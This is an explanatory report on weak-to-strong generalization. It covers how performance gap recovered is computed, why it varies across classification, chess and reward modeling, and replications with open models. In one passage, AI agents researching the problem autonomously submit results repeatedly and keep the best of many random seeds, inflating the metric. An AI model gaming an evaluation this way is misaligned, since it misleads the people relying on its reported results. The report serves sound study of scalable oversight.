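# How weak-to-strong gains vary with capability gap and task family in language models

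## The experiment and how recovered performance is measured

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large pretrained language model is finetuned (trained further, on examples of one task) on answers from a smaller, less accurate model, and usually ends up more accurate than the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and ran the first large study of it at OpenAI, on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They measured the share of the accuracy difference between the two models that the larger one recovered. This share rose with the larger model's size on language classification and fell with it on chess puzzles. It stayed near 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses a person prefers.

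Anyone who has true labels should simply train on those, so the reason for this procedure comes from AI safety, where true labels may not be available. Developers steer today's chat models largely by having people rate outputs and training the models to produce more of what people rate as good. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code and no reviewer can say whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Human supervisors would still produce labels, but the labels would often be wrong. Nobody can run that experiment yet on models that surpass people in general, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, describes the aim in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization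 with scalable oversight* as drawing out the strong model's abilities as though it had been trained on true labels.

The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for humans supervising superhuman models, and Burns and colleagues list the main reasons. Pretraining text contains plenty of human-level work on the tasks tested, so the large model may have been trained on the answers, or something close to them, before finetuning. No such text exists for superhuman tasks. A future model trained on human writing will also probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas current large models have not been specifically trained to predict the mistakes of small ones. Both differences could make the experimental results better than those humans would get when supervising superhuman models.

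### Three training runs

The experiment needs a task with true labels, a small pretrained model, a large pretrained model, and a metric, usually test accuracy. Researchers split the training data in half and proceed as follows.

1. They finetune the small model on the true labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor. They then run it over the second half, which it has not seen, and keep its predictions as the weak labels.
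2. They finetune the large model on the second half using only the weak labels. This is the strong student. If they use the ordinary training loss and make no attempt to correct for bad labels, the run counts as naive finetuning.
3. They finetune a fresh copy of the same large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, and its score represents what the model can do when supervision is not the bottleneck.

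All three scores come from the same test set, marked against true labels. The test examples are kept separate from the training examples because a finetuned model partly memorizes the examples it was trained on, so its labels on those would make it look more accurate than it is.

For their 22 language classification datasets, Burns and colleagues turned every problem into a yes-or-no question and balanced the classes, so that guessing scores 50%. They kept related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half. The weak labels for these datasets were soft, meaning they were the supervisor's probabilities rather than its final answers. For chess, the labels were hard, giving only the move that the supervisor rated most likely. The chess experiment used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for the test. On the preference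 task, the weak label was again a probability. The researchers stopped training early only for the classification students. They chose the stopping point by measuring agreement with *weak* labels on a validation set, because using the true labels would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

Papers seldom discuss which examples the ceiling is trained on. OpenAI's code repository *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) contains two scripts that handle this differently. The original trains the ceiling on the second half of the training data, so the student and ceiling have the same inputs and differ only in their labels. The later script trains every model once on the first half, then uses it as the supervisor in one pairing and the ceiling in another. This saves a good deal of computation in a large sweep, but the student and ceiling are then trained on different examples, so a small part of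 the performance gap between them is due to chance.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarize the three scores in one number:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student recovers 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that reproduced the supervisor's answers exactly would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1. PGR can also be negative, if the student does worse than its supervisor, or greater than 1, if it beats the ceiling.

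Later work has kept the procedure and the formula more or less unchanged. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates both as the pipeline that subsequent work adopted. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues use PGR as the score that AI agents try to raise when they research the problem autonomously. Theorists tend to write PGR in terms of error. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses excess risk, which is the error above the lowest achievable. Subtracting the same constant from all three terms doesn't change the ratio, so PGR has the same value when the risk is the error rate.

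A positive PGR and a high PGR are separate findings. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a study of linear regression, defines the *occurrence* of weak-to-strong generalization as the student having strictly lower error than its teacher, and its *quality* as PGR. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that for students with a linear learning rule, beating the supervisor and reaching the ceiling do not imply each other. For example, suppose a student that cannot represent the true function has a perfect supervisor. The student learns exactly what it would have learned from true labels, so it reaches its ceiling but still performs worse than its supervisor.

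The formula leaves out two other reference points. The first is the large model before finetuning. On chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning, and a PGR above zero doesn't rule this out. The second is a large model finetuned on the few true labels available, which is the realistic alternative. *Discrepancies are Virtue* divides this model's excess risk by the student's. When the ratio is below 1, finetuning directly on the true labels would have been cheaper and more accurate.

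PGR also needs true labels, which would not be available in the situation that motivates the research. Li and Cai show that this is a problem in principle as well as in practice by constructing two worlds that cannot be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data. The inputs, supervisor predictions and students are identical in both, but a given student's squared error is 1 unit higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 units lower in the other.

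### Do gains shrink as the gap widens?

An image experiment in the appendix of the OpenAI paper gives the clearest numbers. Burns and colleagues ran it to avoid the concern about pretraining text. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two linear classifiers on top of frozen image features from DINO, a training method that uses no category labels. One used features from ResNet-50, and the other used features from ViT-B/8, a stronger network. The researchers trained each student on 40,000 ImageNet pictures labeled by AlexNet and tested it on 10,000 more.

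| | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling accuracy | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Ceiling minus supervisor | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| Accuracy gain | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Ceiling minus student | 3.0 points | 10.7 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

When the supervisor stays the same and the student is stronger, the accuracy gain nearly doubles while PGR drops by 16 percentage points. Both measures come from the same three accuracies, and the gain equals PGR multiplied by the gap. The gap grew by a factor of 2.6 and PGR fell to 0.72 times its original value, so the gain grew by a factor of about 1.85. PGR falls whenever the stronger student recovers a smaller share of the increase in the gap than the original student recovered of the original gap. Here the ceiling rose by 11.2 points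 and the student's accuracy rose by 3.5, which is 31% of the increase, compared with the original PGR of 57.8%.

So "do gains shrink?" has no answer until someone names the measure. A person who has only AlexNet's labels and wants the best classifier should pick ViT-B/8 and need not care about PGR. A person who wonders whether weak supervision keeps pace with capability should look at PGR, or at the distance still missing from the ceiling, which more than tripled. (Two students with different architectures do not make a trend, of course. The example is useful for its arithmetic.)

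Raw gains can also mislead when the starting points differ. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), which studies models trained on their own outputs, points out that whatever starts lower gains more raw points for the same effort. It corrects for this by dividing the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. In the image experiment, with AlexNet as the starting point, this gives 9.4% for the first student and 17.5% for the second. The stronger student now has the higher normalized gain because the distance from AlexNet to 100% is the same for both. Whether the normalized gain rises or falls with a stronger student depends on whether we divide by the distance to a perfect score or by the distance to what that student can reach.

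### Small gaps make PGR unstable

If the supervisor scores 78%, the student 79% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.5. A one-point error in the student's measured accuracy would change it to 0 or 1. In general, an error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by that error divided by the gap between the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies, so a one-point error across the ViT-B/8 student's 18.3-point gap would change PGR by only 0.05. When PGR is between 0 and 1, errors in the other two scores have less effect. A small error in the supervisor's score changes PGR by the error times (1 − PGR)/gap, and one in the ceiling's score changes it by the error times PGR/gap.

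*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 against a ceiling of 0.898, and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty in PGR is almost five times that in accuracy, as expected, because PGR divides by the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. These figures imply a gap of about 0.21, which is fairly large for the field.

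Test-set size matters when the gap is small. At 80% accuracy, the sampling error on 10,000 test examples is about 0.4 points, which is 0.2 of PGR if the gap is two points. On 200 examples it is about 2.8 points, more than the whole gap. Scoring all the models on the same examples cancels part of this error, because a hard sample lowers every model's score. The original script that OpenAI released uses 200 test examples by default, and the later script uses 10,000. In the accompanying notes, OpenAI claims results similar to the paper's only for large differences in model size and several random seeds.

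PGR's instability also makes it vulnerable to selection effects. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because the performance gap between them was substantial, and they let their agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates any metric, and it inflates PGR most when the gap is small.

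The ratio is not meaningful when the gap is zero or negative. With a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling at 78% and a student at 77%, the formula returns 1.5, which looks like an excellent result even though the student is the worst of the three models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and reports accuracy beside it throughout. OpenAI's plotting code computes PGR only where the ceiling beats the supervisor. This filter is sensible, but it does not remove pairs whose true gap is zero and whose measured gap is slightly positive by chance. Those pairs produce some of the most extreme values, in both directions.

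### Noisy test labels do not by themselves lower PGR

The "true" labels of a preference dataset are noisy because people often disagree about which of two responses is better. The simplest explanation based on this noise does not account for the low PGR on reward modeling, as a short derivation shows. The derivation is this report's own and not a published result.

Let a model's real accuracy on a two-answer task be *a*. Suppose each test label is wrong with probability *e*, below one half, independently of the input and of what any model predicts. A prediction agrees with the recorded label in two cases. Either the prediction is right and the label is intact, with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or the prediction is wrong and the label is wrong as well, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding them:

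observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

Subtracting one observed accuracy from another removes the constant *e* and leaves the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. PGR is a ratio of two such differences, so this factor cancels. With real accuracies of 60%, 65% and 80% for supervisor, student and ceiling, PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, the observed accuracies become 55%, 57.5% and 65%, and PGR is 2.5/10, still 0.25.

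Noise reduced the accuracy gain from 5 points to 2.5, although the student did not change, so comparing raw gains between a clean task and a noisy one can be misleading. Noise also halved the measured gap, so PGR keeps its expected value but becomes twice as sensitive to sampling error.

The result covers only noise in the test labels. Noise in the training labels can change the real accuracy of the supervisor and the ceiling, and of the student through the supervisor. The result also assumes that the noise is random. If labels are less reliable on hard comparisons, each prediction counts in proportion to 1 − 2*e* for that input, and PGR will drop when the student improves mostly on those comparisons while the ceiling's further lead is on clear ones. If raters have a systematic bias, such as favouring long answers, a ceiling trained on their choices can learn it too, and the test will count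 that as accuracy. Noise could therefore still explain low PGR on preferences, but it would have to be one of these kinds.

### Three ways to measure the capability gap

Researchers put three different quantities on the horizontal axis when they ask how results change with the gap.

Burns and colleagues measure each model's size by its pretraining compute, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's. This measure has a clear meaning within a family of models that share an architecture and a training corpus, as theirs did. Because it does not depend on the task, it can be used to compare classification with chess for the same pair of models.

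Most outside groups work from parameter counts, since developers of open models publish them. Converting parameter counts to compute requires an assumption. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a group that works on open-source models, assumed that training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, which makes compute proportional to parameters squared. Under this assumption, their pair, a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion, differs 16-fold in parameters and about 256-fold in compute. The conversion is rough for models from different makers. There can also be a capability gap with no difference in parameter count. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* pairs Llama2-7B as supervisor with Mistral-7B as student, two models of nominally equal size.

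The third quantity is ceiling accuracy minus supervisor accuracy. It is the only one of the three that measures ability at the task itself, so it can vary widely across tasks for the same pair of models. On four of EleutherAI's datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly, so a 16-fold difference in parameters produced no measurable gap. OpenAI's plotting code similarly places each student by its ceiling accuracy, whereas the paper's charts use compute. A student may therefore appear far ahead of its supervisor on one axis but only slightly ahead on the other.

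Measuring the gap as an accuracy difference has a statistical drawback, because both axes of the plot are calculated from the same measured scores. If an unlucky run leaves the supervisor's score two points too low, the gap and the accuracy gain both rise by two points. Noise like this across many runs will make the plot slope upward even if the real relationship is flat. Gaps measured in compute or parameter count don't have this noise.

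Researchers can widen the gap, however they measure it, by weakening the supervisor or strengthening the student, and these changes may have different effects. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which measures the gap in parameters, reports that a 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a 7-billion supervisor than under a 1.5-billion one. It also reports that going from 3 to 7 billion brought a larger improvement than going from 1.5 to 3 billion. The first result suggests that smaller gaps are better and the second that larger students are better, and a single "gap" variable cannot express both.

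### Medians over tasks and ROC AUC

Burns and colleagues report the median PGR over the 22 language classification datasets. A median is much safer than a mean here because a few datasets with tiny gaps can produce enormous PGRs of either sign. It also counts every dataset equally, however large the gap. If three tasks have gaps of 2, 10 and 30 points and students gain 1.8, 5 and 3 points, the PGRs are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with a median of 0.5. Yet the students recovered 9.8 of the 42 available points, or 23%. Both figures are correct, but the median describes the typical task rather than the total recovered.

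The median dataset can change from one model size to the next, so a median curve can rise smoothly without following any single dataset, and results on some datasets may fall while it rises. Readers also cannot calculate the median PGR from the median accuracies, because the median of a set of ratios is generally not the ratio of the medians.

EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on how the model ranks examples, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for answering "yes". If a supervisor says "yes" too often, and the student learns to do the same but ranks the examples better, PGR may be low when computed from accuracy but high when computed from AUC. A PGR of 0.6 in AUC is not directly comparable with a PGR of 0.6 in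 accuracy, even for the same three models. The label-noise result also applies to AUC. If the classes are balanced and labels flip at random, the observed AUC is *e* + (1 − 2*e*) times the real one, and the factor cancels as before.

AUC has no advantage when a task is nearly solved. All of EleutherAI's models had AUCs above 0.999 on four datasets. The team left these datasets out of its later comparisons because a gap of less than 0.001 gives a ratio that is mostly noise.

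## The original results on classification, chess and reward modeling

In the experiments that Burns and colleagues published in December 2023, the largest student was the base version of GPT-4, which was pretrained on text but not trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The other models in the series were smaller, and the smallest used roughly a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model from this series with about GPT-2's ability, since the series did not include the models that OpenAI released as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

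With naive finetuning, students beat their supervisors on all three task families and in nearly every pairing of sizes. The share of the gap they recovered varied widely.

| | PGR with very weak supervisors | PGR in the better cases | Larger student, same supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification (median of 22 datasets) | Above 20% | Often above 50%, with the largest students | PGR rises |
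| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors | Above 40%, across small gaps in compute | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | Roughly 10% | Almost never above 20%, even across small gaps | PGR stays roughly constant |

A chess student close in size to its supervisor can recover more of the performance gap than almost any reward model did. At the largest size differences, reward models still recover about 10% of the performance gap, while chess students recover almost none.

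### Twenty-two language datasets

The classification datasets cover reading comprehension, commonsense and science questions, sentiment, grammar, paraphrase, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and moral judgment. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into items that each paired the question with one candidate answer, and the model labeled each pair correct or incorrect. They also replaced the model's output layer, which normally scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that has two outputs. The new layer started with the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1".

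PGR on these language datasets rose with student size and with supervisor size. A larger student widens the compute gap and a larger supervisor narrows it, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine PGR. Burns and colleagues remark that naive PGR increased or stayed roughly constant with larger gaps on language and reward modeling. For language, this is true when the gap widens because the student grows, but not when it widens because the supervisor shrinks. On chess, PGR falls in both cases.

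When a larger student has both a higher ceiling and a higher PGR on a dataset, the accuracy gain grows faster than the gap. A larger student was therefore the better choice on the typical language task, whether measured by PGR or by accuracy gain.

Burns and colleagues give two figures for the most extreme pairings. In the introduction, they write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. In the results, they report a median PGR of about 25% for the largest student under the smallest supervisor. Both can be true if the GPT-2-level model is much larger than the smallest supervisor, but they do not say where it falls on the compute scale. The lower figure is safer to quote for the widest gap.

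The results behind the median also vary widely. Burns and colleagues chart accuracy separately for each of the 22 datasets, using very different vertical scales. One runs from 84% to 98%, another from 80% to 90%, another from 50% to 70%, and several from 50% to 90%. On a scale from 80% to 90%, the gap can be at most 10 points, so PGR is much less stable there than on a dataset with a 40-point gap.

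On some of the datasets, accuracy eventually falls as the student grows, even when the student trains on true labels. This can raise PGR without any improvement in the student, because a lower ceiling shrinks the denominator. With a supervisor at 60% and a student at 65%, lowering the ceiling from 80% to 75% raises PGR from 25% to 33%. A few such datasets would not change the median across all 22 datasets much, but Burns and colleagues don't report how many there are. They also replaced the dataset names in the charts with random numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see that results differ between datasets but can't tell whether the moral-judgment tasks behave differently from the science questions.

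Two checks make the classification result more credible. The team tuned its training settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so neither GPT-4 nor the other fourteen datasets influenced those choices. It also repeated the experiment on a subset of the datasets, freezing the pretrained models and training only a linear classifier on top of each. The results were qualitatively similar, so the effect on language classification does not seem to depend on updating the whole network.

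### Chess puzzles

The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess. Each consists of a position and the best sequence of moves from it, but the model has to find only the first move. It receives the position as the list of moves that led there, in the same notation as the chess games in its pretraining data, and writes its answer as text. The answer to one easy puzzle is "Qxc1+", which means that the queen captures on c1 and gives check.

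A weak supervisor can mislabel a larger share of its student's training examples on chess puzzles than on a balanced yes-or-no task, because a guessed chess move is almost always wrong. If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, 80% of the student's training examples give a wrong move as the answer. On the yes-or-no task, a supervisor that guesses at random still gets about half the labels right.

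With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and student accuracy stayed flat as student size increased. Larger supervisors raised PGR substantially, to more than 40% for some pairs with a small gap in compute. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

As in the ImageNet experiment, the falling PGR does not mean that larger students do worse. The published accuracy curves mostly flatten as the gap widens, while the ceiling continues to climb. Burns and colleagues mention that the curves may turn downward at the largest sizes, but only as a possibility. The more secure finding is that naive finetuning gave the larger chess students little or no benefit from their additional ability. (Training a chain of intermediate-sized models worked better.)

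### Reward modeling

The third task comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a reward model on people's preferences and then train a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues studied only the first step.

The model reads the conversation with one response and produces a score, then does the same with the other response. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

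P(second response preferred) = σ(score of second − score of first)

If the supervisor scores the first response 0.7 and the second 1.2, the difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 that the second is better. The student trains toward that probability rather than toward a hard label for the second response.

Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and a supervisor close to the student's own size hardly helped. The accuracy scale in Burns and colleagues' chart for this task runs from about 60% to 72%, so the gap is at most around 12 points, and recovering a tenth of it adds at most a little over one point. At a constant PGR the gain grows as the ceiling rises, but with PGR at 10%, each extra point of ceiling adds 0.1 points to the student's accuracy and 0.9 points to its distance from the ceiling.

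This result matters most for safety because it is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots. In their December 2023 list of findings, Burns and colleagues wrote that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. They changed this to "may scale poorly" in the 2024 conference version. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because they measured how accurately reward models predict preferences but did not train a chatbot against them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a low PGR would affect a chatbot's behavior.

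Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the reward-modeling experiment, because the comparisons come from several proprietary datasets that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues don't report the number of comparisons or how often raters agreed with one another, so outsiders cannot estimate the sampling error in a one-point gain or judge how much of the low PGR comes from this particular dataset. The main illustration of the reward-modeling result also uses a smaller student than the other two tasks, a "3.5-level" model instead of GPT-4.

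The chess results are easier to check because the puzzles are public, although the original models are not. Burns and colleagues' released code re-implements only binary classification and the separate image experiment. Most of the independent evidence therefore concerns classification, where EleutherAI later found consistent gains on 21 language datasets with open models.

### Three training recipes

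The task was not the only thing that differed among the three families. Burns and colleagues also trained the models differently.

| | Language classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Probabilities for two classes | A move, written as text | One score per response |
| Weak label | Soft: the supervisor's probabilities | Hard: the supervisor's most likely move | Soft: a probability from the difference in scores |
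| Passes over the data (epochs) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, by agreement with weak labels | No | No |
| Accuracy of a random guess | 50% | Close to 0% | 50% |
| Reported PGR | Median of 22 datasets | One dataset | One mixture of datasets |

Several of these choices could change PGR on their own, so the difference between 50% on language and 10% on reward modeling doesn't cleanly measure how much harder preferences are to supervise. A soft label of 0.55 for the wrong answer pulls the student only slightly in the wrong direction, whereas a hard label gives a wrong chess move the same weight as a correct one. More passes over the weak labels also give the student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, naive finetuning should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly.

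On language tasks, they compared three stopping points: the step with the best accuracy on true labels, the step with the best agreement with weak labels, and the end of training. The first uses labels that the experiment is supposed to do without, so it serves only as a comparison. It raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training and by 10 over stopping on weak labels, so the rule they used, stopping on weak labels, added about 5 points. On reward modeling, stopping at the best step typically added about 5 points. By this rough estimate, early stopping accounts for only a small part of the difference between language and reward modeling.

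The number of epochs doesn't obviously explain the low result on reward modeling either. If repeated exposure to weak labels harms students, reward models should have been harmed least, because they trained for only one epoch. Students with supervisors near their own size usually kept improving throughout that epoch, so stopping them earlier would not have helped. A longer run might have helped, but it might also have raised the ceiling.

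The difference in training recipes is more likely to have affected the opposite slopes for language and chess. On language tasks and reward modeling, students far ahead of their supervisors tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Early stopping removes some of that decline. The language students had early stopping, while the chess students trained for five epochs on hard labels without it. If large chess students went through the same rise and decline, part of the fall in PGR with student size comes from the recipe rather than from chess. The size of that part is unknown, because Burns and colleagues published accuracy during training for the other two families but not for chess, and did not report chess runs with soft labels, fewer epochs or early stopping.

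Comparisons within a task family are much more reliable than comparisons between families, because the training recipe is the same at every model size. With the same supervisor, larger chess students recovered a smaller share of the gap than smaller ones. Stronger supervisors produced better students on both language and chess. These findings describe naive finetuning under one recipe, which may suit some model sizes better than others. Differences between language datasets don't come from the number of epochs or the type of label, though they may partly reflect how many training examples each dataset has.

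### Chess students that did worse than untrained models

OpenAI had included chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data, but only from players with an Elo chess rating of at least 1800, which is well above beginner level. The games contain the moves people played, which are often not the best ones. Base models could still solve some of the puzzles zero-shot (without any finetuning), and larger models solved more. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the zero-shot accuracy of a model of the same size.

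This can happen even when PGR is positive. In an invented example, a large base model solves 45% of chess puzzles zero-shot and its supervisor solves 20%. After training on the supervisor's moves, the large model solves 30%, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is (30 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 17%, because the student beats its supervisor by 10 points, but finetuning has lowered the large model's accuracy by 15 points.

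A positive PGR therefore shows that the student is better than its supervisor, which may have been true before training on the weak labels. Showing that the labels improved the student, or drew out an ability it could not already use, requires a comparison with the student before this training. On chess, that comparison matters most when the capability gap is widest, because the base model is strong and the labels are poor.

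Wrong labels may not be the only cause of the damage. Burns and colleagues also finetuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only, with rating limits between 800 and 1300. (Lichess rates a puzzle by how well people do on it.) The models beat their zero-shot accuracy on the full range of test puzzles, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse. Even with correct labels, finetuning can evidently shift a model toward the kind of puzzle in its training set and make it somewhat worse on harder ones. A weak supervisor that gets mostly easy puzzles right could have a similar effect, but this experiment does not test that directly.

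Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a ratio that includes the missing baseline. They divide the improvement from weak labels by the improvement from true labels, and measure both from the student's untrained accuracy:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

In the invented chess example, recovery is (30 − 45)/(80 − 45), or −43%, which makes the harm plain.

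The two ratios can differ just as sharply on real data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five question-answering datasets, with a 1-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo2 family as supervisor. Unlike Burns and colleagues, they did not finetune the supervisor, which scored 43.1%. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. PGR is therefore 83%, but recovery is only 12%, because the weak labels added 0.9 points while true labels added 7.4. For the 7-billion-parameter student, PGR is almost the same, at 85%, but recovery is 48%.

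A high PGR can also accompany a real gain from weak labels. With a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor from another open family, Qwen3, the 14-billion-parameter student improved from 79.4% to 86.0% after training on weak labels, compared with 87.0% after training on true labels. Its PGR is 97% and its recovery is 87%.

Untrained accuracy is also a flawed baseline, because it depends on how researchers present the task. On chess puzzles, every untrained model that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested scored 0.0% in their setup, so no student could fall below it. Burns and colleagues wrote their puzzles in the same format as the pretraining games, which gives the base model a much better chance to use what it learned in pretraining. A low zero-shot score may reflect an unfamiliar format as well as a lack of ability.

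Some of the rise in PGR with student size in language classification may come from abilities that the students could already use before they saw any weak labels. On seven of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was poor for most models in the GPT-4 family and much higher for the largest, which also had the highest PGR as students.

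## Replications on language classification with open models

OpenAI's original models are not public, so outside groups repeat the classification experiment with open-weight models. Many of these tests pair one supervisor with one student. A single pair can show that PGR is positive, but testing whether PGR rises with student size requires students of several sizes trained by the same supervisor.

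A run of OpenAI's released code on two GPT-2 models shows that one small pair provides little evidence. GPT-2, the supervisor, scored 65.0%. GPT-2 Medium scored 65.5% after training on its labels and 69.9% after training on true labels, so PGR is 0.5/4.9, or about 0.10. The half-point gain is five answers on a 1,000-question test, which could easily be luck. A fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on the same weak labels scored 65.2%, so using the larger student added only 0.3 points. Using a better supervisor added much more, as GPT-2 Medium scored 68.9% when trained on labels from another GPT-2 Medium.

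### One pair across 21 datasets

EleutherAI ran a much larger single-pair test, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The 25 datasets were the original 22, a second version of one of them, and two others. The team excluded four that every model had nearly solved, and PGR was positive on all of the remaining 21. If positive and negative results were equally likely, that would happen by chance about once in two million tries. The datasets are not fully independent (two contain the same science questions, with and without supporting text), but chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

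The amount recovered varied greatly across datasets. The study tests whether weak-to-strong generalization occurs with open models, but it used only one student, so it cannot show whether PGR rises with student size.

Nor was the default recipe quite naive finetuning. EleutherAI used a log-confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had introduced to keep students from copying their supervisor's errors. It mixes each weak label with the answer that the student currently favors:

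training target = ½ × weak label + ½ × student's own answer (0 or 1)

The team also trained students with the ordinary loss, and the difference was small. The log-confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not significant in either of EleutherAI's tests, which account for the size of each difference (*p* = .135 in a paired *t*-test and *p* = .079 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test). A test that only counts wins would give a one-sided *p* of about .013, so the margins on the five datasets where the log-confidence loss did worse must have been large compared with many of the margins where it did better. The log-confidence loss may help a little on a typical dataset, but this is weak evidence for it.

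The other modifications did no better:

- **Relabeling by the student.** The trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- **Other losses.** One version penalized uncertain predictions. Another trained only on examples about which the student was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than the ordinary loss.
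- **Probes.** The team fitted simple classifiers to the activations in Llama's middle layer, using the weak labels. It tried them as replacements for the student, as a filter to discard the most doubtful tenth of the labels, and as a source of new labels. They occasionally beat the student but did badly on many datasets.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student "knows" about these tasks. The failure of several modifications fits that idea but doesn't establish it, since others might have worked. PGR can't establish it either, because a student might fall below its ceiling if training didn't draw out all of its knowledge, or if the ceiling model learned something new from the true labels.

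The team also warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models. Its parameters-squared conversion, with about 2 trillion parameters assumed for GPT-4, puts Llama 3 8B at about one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen at about one sixteen-millionth. Burns and colleagues found little benefit from the confidence loss in that region. (If Llama 3 had more training text per parameter than GPT-4, it belongs higher on the scale.)

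*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends this setup to 12 pairs on 15 of the tasks, but all of its students have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it can't test for a trend with student size either.

### One student under two supervisors

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* follows the original recipe more closely, using OpenAI's code with the default settings, soft labels and two epochs of training. The student is always Qwen-14B, and the supervisor is either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The naive finetuning results, a baseline for the paper's own method, show the effect of widening the gap by using a weaker supervisor.

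| Dataset | Ceiling | GPT-2 → student | PGR | Qwen-1.8B → student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 93.4% | 64.7% → 77.9% | 46% | 83.8% → 88.1% | 45% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 89.9% | 64.9% → 65.9% | 4% | 78.9% → 80.9% | 18% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 89.7% | 67.2% → 72.0% | 21% | 79.1% → 81.4% | 21% |

On SciQ, using the weaker supervisor tripled the accuracy gap but left PGR unchanged, so the accuracy gain also tripled, from 4.3 to 13.2 points. The student was still 10 points less accurate than with the stronger supervisor. CosmosQA showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. On BoolQ, the weaker supervisor lowered both the gain and PGR. Burns and colleagues found that median PGR rose with supervisor size, but here only the BoolQ results clearly match that finding.

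The differences between datasets are larger than the differences between supervisors. When trained on GPT-2's labels, the same student recovered 46% of the gap on science questions and 4% on yes-or-no reading questions, although GPT-2 was about equally accurate on both. Anyone who replicated the experiment on only one of these datasets could conclude that the method works well or that it barely works, depending on which one they chose.

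### Pythia students from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of student sizes among the replications with open models. The paper is about combining several weak supervisors, but its baselines use one supervisor at a time, so they repeat the original experiment. Six models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, make 15 supervisor-student pairs. The datasets are QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about how one quantity affects another, and ARC, a set of science questions that mostly have four options.

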